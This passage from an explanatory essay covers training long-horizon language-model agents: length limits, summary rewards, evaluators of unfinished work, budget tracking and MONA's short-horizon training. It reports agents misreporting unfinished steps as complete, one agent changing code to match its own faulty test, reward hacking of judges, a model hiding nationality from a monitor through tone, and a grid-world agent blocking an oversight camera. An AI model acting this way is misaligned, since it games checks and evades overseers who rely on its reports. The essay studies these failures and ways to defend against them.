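*DAPO* (2025) argues that penalising every cut-off answer adds noise to training, because the penalty does not distinguish faulty reasoning from excessive length. Masking these answers made training more stable. *DAPO* also proposes a penalty that increases gradually with length. For example, if the penalty rises from 0 at 16,000 tokens to 1 at 20,000, a correct answer of 18,000 tokens scores half a point instead of a full one.

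An unfinished answer is useless to the person who asked, so masking has a drawback here that Pardo's robots did not face. In the *Skywork* experiments, one form of masking kept raising accuracy on finished answers, but overall accuracy did not keep rising as it did without masking. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Skywork team left masking out because it did not help in later stages with a 32,000-token limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also found that training without masking worked better in its last stage, at the same limit. When the limit is this high, an overlong answer is more likely to be a real failure to finish.

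Another solution is to raise the limit in stages. The survey describes how DeepScaleR raised it from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000, and performance improved each time. The original TD-MPC also lengthened its planning window gradually, but it did so because its model was inaccurate.

The training formula can itself push answers towards the length limit. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method that averages its loss over all the tokens of an answer. With a common setting, PPO favours shorter answers when the reward is positive and longer ones when it is negative. A model that keeps failing at hard problems would therefore write longer and longer answers. If the trainer also scored cut-off answers as wrong, the extra length could cause further failures.

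These experiments concern single answers, mostly in mathematics. They make it plausible that a length limit in training could cause an agent to wrap up early, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but none of them tested agents for this.

### Rewarding a summary for what follows

An agent on a long task may fill its context window several times and continue from a summary each time. If training treated each window as a separate episode, the summary would come at the end of the episode and earn no reward for helping in the next one. A fishery plan with a fixed end date can similarly give no value to the fish left in the water. Rewarding summaries for looking complete might not solve this, because a fluent summary may omit a file name that the agent needs in the next window.

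Several recent methods instead base the reward on the task's final result. *ACM* (2026) describes one of them, SUPO, which summarises past turns during training, so a single run extends across several summaries. A good result then reinforces both the actions and the summaries that led to it.

When a whole run receives a single reward, it is hard to tell which of the model's summaries helped. *ReSum* (2026) addresses this by branching the run into a tree at the points where the model summarises, and comparing the branches. Suppose a model writes two summaries of the same work and continues four times from each. If three continuations succeed from the first summary and one from the second, their estimated values are 0.75 and 0.25. The average is 0.5, so training can favour the first summary by 0.25 and disfavour the second by the same amount. This method estimates each summary's value directly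 from the continuations, without a learned value function, but the model has to carry out the later work several times.

Such training also needs an agent that can make use of a good summary. If every continuation fails, all summaries have an estimated value of zero, so training cannot favor the better ones. *ACM* reports that with a small model, Qwen3-4B, managing the context had a measurable benefit only once the model could sustain long runs on hard tasks.

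Other developers train the summariser separately. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trains an external context manager and leaves the agent unchanged. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a small model on about 5,000 recorded runs, mainly of web-search and coding agents, to compress other agents' histories. On a test of document research, it cut the text the agent had to read by more than 70% and the cost per question by 77%, while the F1 score fell by only 0.04 compared with keeping the full history. On both of its benchmarks, it also did better than agents that summarised their own work. So a summariser can be useful without being trained together with the agent that reads its summaries. It is still unclear whether rewarding summaries for later success adds much. Finding out would take a comparison on the same tasks with the same agent.

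A summary is also hard to correct once the original history is gone. *MEMENTO* (2026) keeps earlier notes as checkpoints. If the agent has little confidence in its answer, it returns to a checkpoint and continues differently. This gives it a second chance after a bad decision, but only if it made that decision after the checkpoint and has little confidence in the resulting answer.

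## Which repairs carry over to AI agents?

Control theorists can prove that their repairs work because they have a model of the system, an objective they can calculate and a search that finds a plan within the constraints. A language-model agent usually has none of these. Developers can still apply the same repairs to agents, but they can only find out by experiment whether the repairs help.

| Repair | What the proof assumes | Counterpart for an agent | Weak point of the counterpart |
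|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal constraint | A fallback that can safely continue from every permitted end state | Every session must end with passing tests and a written record | Tests cover only part of what matters |
| Terminal value | A score that falls by at least the cost of each fallback step | A model that scores unfinished work | The agent can learn to please the model |
| Longer window | An accurate model and a limit on the cost of recovery | Larger context windows and budgets | The agent may not use them |
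| Known time left | A real end after which nothing counts | A running count of the remaining budget | Somebody may need the work afterwards |
| Geometric discounting | Weights that shrink by the same factor at every step | Stopping at random | Distant losses still count for little |

### Ending every session in a checked state

With version control, Anthropic's clean-state rule for coding sessions has a kind of fallback, because the next session can always return to the last version that passed its tests. This fallback is weaker than a controller's because it preserves the old features but does not show that the agent can build the next one.

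In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine models on 69 programming tasks. Each task is a chain of 5 to 15 requests, such as moving an interpreter to the next version of its language. The agent has two to four hours for each request and starts from the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests then check the new requirements and, in most tasks, the old ones too. Agents passed 70.2% of requests when they had passed the previous one, but only 14.1% when they had failed it.

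The gap suggests that a good end state helps a lot, but it overstates the effect, because weak models and hard tasks produce consecutive failures regardless of the state of the code, and a fault left from one step can also make the next step's tests fail. Zeng and colleagues leave for future work a comparison in which each step starts from correct code.

The guarantee that Köhler and colleagues describe holds only for a planner that starts with a permitted plan, and most of the coding runs did not meet this condition. In the first fifth of a task, only 34.9% of runs had passed every step so far, and by the last fifth the share was 9.0%. A controller that met the guarantee's conditions would have kept passing in every run that began well.

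A scaffold cannot rely on the agent to say whether its work is in order. The hidden tests failed 57% of the steps that agents reported as complete with no shortcomings, compared with 65% of all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative, with corresponding figures of 26% and 43%. In about a quarter of failed steps, the agent listed failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left. A scaffold could catch these cases by keeping the session open.

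Faults that the available tests miss are harder to catch. One agent wrote a page-layout program that passed every public test but sized floating elements incorrectly. Two public tests covered the layout of such elements, compared with 22 hidden tests. Another agent wrote its own test for a mail server and put two arguments in the wrong order. It then changed the server to match the test, in effect choosing its own terminal constraint, although the correct specification was in its workspace. In runs that passed the same steps, agents more often compared their work with an independent reference, such as an official conformance suite or the original program.

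Small gaps in the tests add up over a long project. Suppose one session in five introduces a serious fault and the tests catch 80% of these. Then 4% of sessions end with a hidden fault, and after 25 sessions the chance of at least one such fault is 64%.

### Scoring unfinished work

Programs that search over a language model's possible answers differ mainly in how they score the states they reach, according to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026). Some score only finished answers, while others score partial answers with a learned value function or a process reward model, which judges intermediate steps.

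Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, built an evaluator of this kind for coding agents.

1. The agent writes several continuations of the same unfinished work.
2. The program retrieves lessons from earlier tasks on which the evaluator had ranked attempts badly.
3. A language model writes weighted criteria for this task and stage, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug before editing.
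4. The model scores every continuation on these criteria, citing evidence from the agent's actions, and takes the weighted average.
5. The program extends the most promising continuations and drops any that score below the work they started from.

The last rule resembles the requirement in stability proofs that the optimal cost fall at every step, except that here only an estimate has to improve. The scores can be inaccurate as long as they rank the continuations correctly. If two continuations have success chances of 60% and 40%, scores of 0.9 and 0.8 lead to the same choice as accurate scores would.

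The table shows the share of 500 real programming issues solved when the program chooses one of eight attempts.

| How the program chooses | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| Best comparison method, which judges finished attempts | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Evaluator of unfinished work, 60-step limit | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% |

The evaluator thus achieved about half of the possible improvement over random choice. With a 20-step limit, it still beat the comparison method on Nemotron (64.8%) and used about 15% of the tokens. Yao and colleagues think early judgement is possible because the agents rarely change their minds about what causes a bug, even when they recover from smaller mistakes.

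The same idea can shorten training. Qwen 3.5 9B was trained on attempts stopped after 40 steps, with the evaluator's score as the reward and no final tests needed. It solved 51.6% of test issues, compared with 49.7% after training on complete attempts, and training used 53% fewer tokens. The accuracy gain is small, and the published error margins leave out variation between training runs. The scoring criteria also came from earlier complete attempts with known results. During training, the evaluator's ranking of pairs of attempts agreed with the final tests only 60.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

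*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar benefit for language-model search agents whose attempts were cut off during training. Scoring these attempts as zero gave the lowest accuracy of the designs compared. Estimating what each attempt might have been worth, the same bootstrapping that had worked for simulated robots, gave higher accuracy. The best version counted half of the estimate early in training and all of it later.

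### Pleasing the evaluator

Training can worsen a planner's tendency to choose overrated states, because the agent learns what the evaluator overrates and produces more of it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want.

Agents in *Gaia2* (2026) learned to add increasingly complex code-like strings to their actions, until the language model judge mistakenly approved the result. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models appended an unrelated problem they had already solved. The evaluator graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. Other models split easy operations into many steps, which raised the share of correct steps. For example, an answer with one correct step and one wrong step scores 50%, but splitting the correct step into nine raises the score to 90%.

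A better evaluator delays the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions with two judges. The weaker judge agreed with a panel of reference judges 76–82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. Under the weaker judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off, peaking at 0.293 at step 200. Under the stronger judge, the panel's score was still rising when it reached 0.316 at the end of training. The stronger judge costs much more to run.

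Designers can also avoid rewarding actions that accomplish nothing. *SWE-MILE* (2026) scores each file needed for a repair at 0 if the agent has not seen it, 0.2 if its path has appeared in search results, and 1 if the agent has read it. The reward depends on increases in this score, which never falls, so opening the same file ten times earns no more than opening it once. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) deals with agents that rerun the same test to look persistent. It adds simple programs that subtract reward for repetition and for commands that do nothing. These programs can never add reward, so an agent cannot earn extra reward from them.

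These remedies only block tricks that someone has thought of. Using an evaluator only to choose among eight attempts is probably safer than using it as a training reward, because eight attempts give an agent few chances to find the evaluator's errors, while training reinforces whatever the evaluator scores highly.

### More room, and knowing how much is left

A longer horizon N changes a controller's plan because N is part of the calculation, whereas a larger budget only lets an agent continue for longer. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with different limits on web searches and page visits on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching. In the last row of the table, the scaffold also showed the model its remaining budget.

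| Uses allowed per tool | Searches made | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ |
| 10, with the remaining budget shown | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ |

When the limit rose from 30 to 100, the agent made almost no additional searches. It stopped because it believed it had an answer or was stuck, although its context window still had room.

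Newer models given harder work also stop early. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the typical failed step used between 24% and 37% of its allowed time. Successful and failed sessions on the same step lasted about equally long, so the runs cannot show whether more time would have helped.

The last row of the table comes from Budget Tracker, which requires no training. It adds a short guideline at the start and a count of used and remaining calls after every tool response. With a limit of 100 calls, it raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions. Some of these gains are within the variation between runs, but because accuracy rose in every combination, chance is unlikely to explain them all.

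The same group's fuller method, BATS, keeps a tree of completed and failed subtasks and checks each proposed answer against the clues in the question. It then accepts the answer, continues the same line of search or switches to another, depending partly on the remaining budget. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly, about twice the plain agent's score. A version that stopped at the first accepted answer scored 18.7%, so much of the gain came from spending the rest of the budget on new attempts. Removing the checking module from that version lowered its score to 15.4%.

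A search question ends when the agent answers it, so these experiments could not reveal any harm to later work. On a job that another session will continue, a visible count might encourage the agent to wrap up early, as Cognition saw Devin do. On such a job, the agent also needs a reason to leave the work in good order.

### Ending at random

An agent cannot exploit the last step if it never knows which step is the last. Suppose that after every step the task continues with probability γ and otherwise stops. The agent receives the reward r(t) only if the task has continued t times, which has probability γᵗ. Its expected total is therefore

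> r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …

An agent with an endless task and geometric discounting maximises this same sum. Lattimore and Hutter mention this equivalence as a philosophical justification for discounting, because the agent might die at any step and not care about what follows. Since the chance of continuing never changes, an agent that has survived 500 steps expects as many further steps as it did at the start.

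If a task continues after each step with probability γ = 0.98, it lasts 50 steps on average. An agent facing this random end would consume 2% of the stock each step, while the stock grows by 20% a step, and would never binge as it did before a fixed end date. This leaves stock for whoever comes next, even though the agent places no value on that person's needs.

Random stopping also changes repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier (3 points each for cooperating, 5 for defecting alone, 1 each if both defect), suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Cooperating earns 3/(1 − γ) in total, while defecting earns 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good whenever γ is ½ or more, and this calculation stays the same from round to round.

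An agent still gives little weight to distant losses when its tasks end at random. If a task continues with probability γ = 0.98 after each step, a loss 50 steps away counts for 36% of its size, and one 100 steps away counts for 13%. Real tasks also need a maximum length. With a limit of 200 steps, fewer than 2% of tasks reach it, but an agent that knows the limit can still exploit the last step when it gets there.

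There is little evidence from language models, and it comes from games. Teo's Qwen models were more generous in games of indefinite length, but they didn't exploit the last round of fixed-length games, so the result doesn't show whether a random end would prevent such exploitation. A better test would use a model that does defect in a known last round, as Gemini 3 Pro did, and change only the stopping rule. To test working agents, a developer could hand the job to another agent at random times and compare the state of the work with its state at scheduled handovers.

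### Why some researchers want short horizons

Most of these repairs make an agent give more weight to the future. An agent that values the future also has reasons to influence it, for example by weakening the tests later used to judge its work. *Instrumental convergence* is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same useful means, such as resources or freedom from interference. Some safety researchers therefore want training to keep an agent's planning horizon short.

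So far, the evidence that language models behave this way is mixed. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) found that agents rarely broke rules to gain such an advantage. They did so more often when the shortcut was useful or necessary for finishing the task, and this had a larger effect than raising the stakes. The paper found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) followed one family of models, OLMo-3, through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and found that this behaviour can become less common during training. Both papers studied current models, while the case for short horizons is mainly about much more capable ones.

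The most developed proposal is Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the reward for that step plus all expected later rewards. MONA adjusts it to increase only

> the immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. In planning terms, the agent has a window of one step, and the overseer supplies the terminal value. The overseer must predict this value without seeing how the action turns out.

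MONA targets reward hacks that take several steps, where an early action helps only by setting up a later one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA training gives the agent no incentive, at any step, to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for its current action, for instance by making a bad action look good.

### Three experiments

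Each experiment compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the two experiments with language models, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could influence the first step.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA it earned less reward but wrote better code. The experimenters had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it.

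In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model made nearly perfect decisions and almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The model trained with MONA was right about 70% of the time, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

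The monitor apparently did not teach the model to hide the information. In one run, the experimenters accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still concealed it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third was a small grid world in which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box, then push both boxes in and earn two points. An agent optimised over one step pushed in a single box, as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the experimenters added errors to the overseer's predictions, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without leading the agent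 to block the camera.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the released results for a neural-network version of this task. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA led to no hacking and to the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases.

### Approval without looking at results

MONA's protection depends on calculating the approval without using outcomes. In another version of the loan task, the experimenters gave the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and used the copy's decision to calculate the approval. The agent soon learned to convey nationality to the copy.

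This restriction conflicts with several of the repairs above. Yao and colleagues built the criteria for their training experiment by comparing successful and failed attempts, and methods that reward a summary for the success of later work use outcomes even more directly. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah rule out rewards derived from results. Learning from outcomes makes an evaluator better at predicting success, but it can also teach the evaluator to approve strategies that no overseer understands.

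MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as the appended maths problem and the strings that confused a judge. In the programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, though a penalty on long programs outweighed the reward for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to detect, and advise making each step small enough that it can't do unacceptable harm by itself.

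The restriction can prevent an agent from learning good plans that surprise its overseer. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer who disapproved of such moves would have trained it not to play them. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They do not recommend it for present systems, because they think monitoring and correcting the reward are enough there.

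One commenter on the post objected that an agent trained to use a computer this way would learn actions that look good to its judges but accomplish little. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the overseer sees the history and can correct course. If the overseer approves a click on the wrong link, it can approve going back at the next step, so the agent might be inefficient but not useless. He also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each action and treating perhaps a hundred clicks as one step.

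Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid world with a learned one, which scored each action by the predicted chance of intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of hacking. The best run had no hacking, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run trained for just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the agent may have learned too little to hack. The result leaves open whether a learned overseer can be both safe and useful.

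### Who has to foresee the damage?

The objection to short horizons is that an agent has no reason to prevent damage it will not be scored on. In MONA, the overseer's approval gives the agent that reason. An overseer who knows that another session will continue the work can approve of writing notes and disapprove of skipping tests. How well this works depends on how well the overseer judges the later effects of the agent's actions.

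In the fishery, the fish density can depend heavily on the price put on fish left in the water. Suppose the fleet considers only the present moment, and an overseer credits it with a fixed price for every unit of fish left. The fleet then fishes whenever the density is above 2/(2 − price), and the density settles at that level.

| Overseer's price per unit of fish | Density of fish | Profit per unit of time |
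|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.0 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.1 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 1.27 | 2.75 | 5.1 |
| 1.50 | 4.00 | 2.0 |

With the right price, the short-sighted fleet does as well as any planner could. It loses a fifth of the profit if the price is about a fifth too low, and three-fifths if the price is about a fifth too high.

Training over a longer period can correct a mistake that nobody foresaw, provided the damage appears before the training episode ends. In the code-search problem from *SlopCodeBench*, an overseer who did not expect the later languages might have approved a program written only for Python. Training on the results of all checkpoints would have penalised that program, but it would also have rewarded any trick that made later tests easier to pass.

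Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise in which the agent optimises its rewards over M steps and the overseer's approval accounts for what happens after that. This is a receding-horizon planner's objective with a human judgement as the terminal value. In the grid world, a larger M generally improved performance but made the hack more likely. A fairly large M seems reasonable for ordinary programming, where later tests reveal most damage and people can undo it. The case for a small M is strongest where an agent could corrupt the later tests themselves or do irreversible harm.
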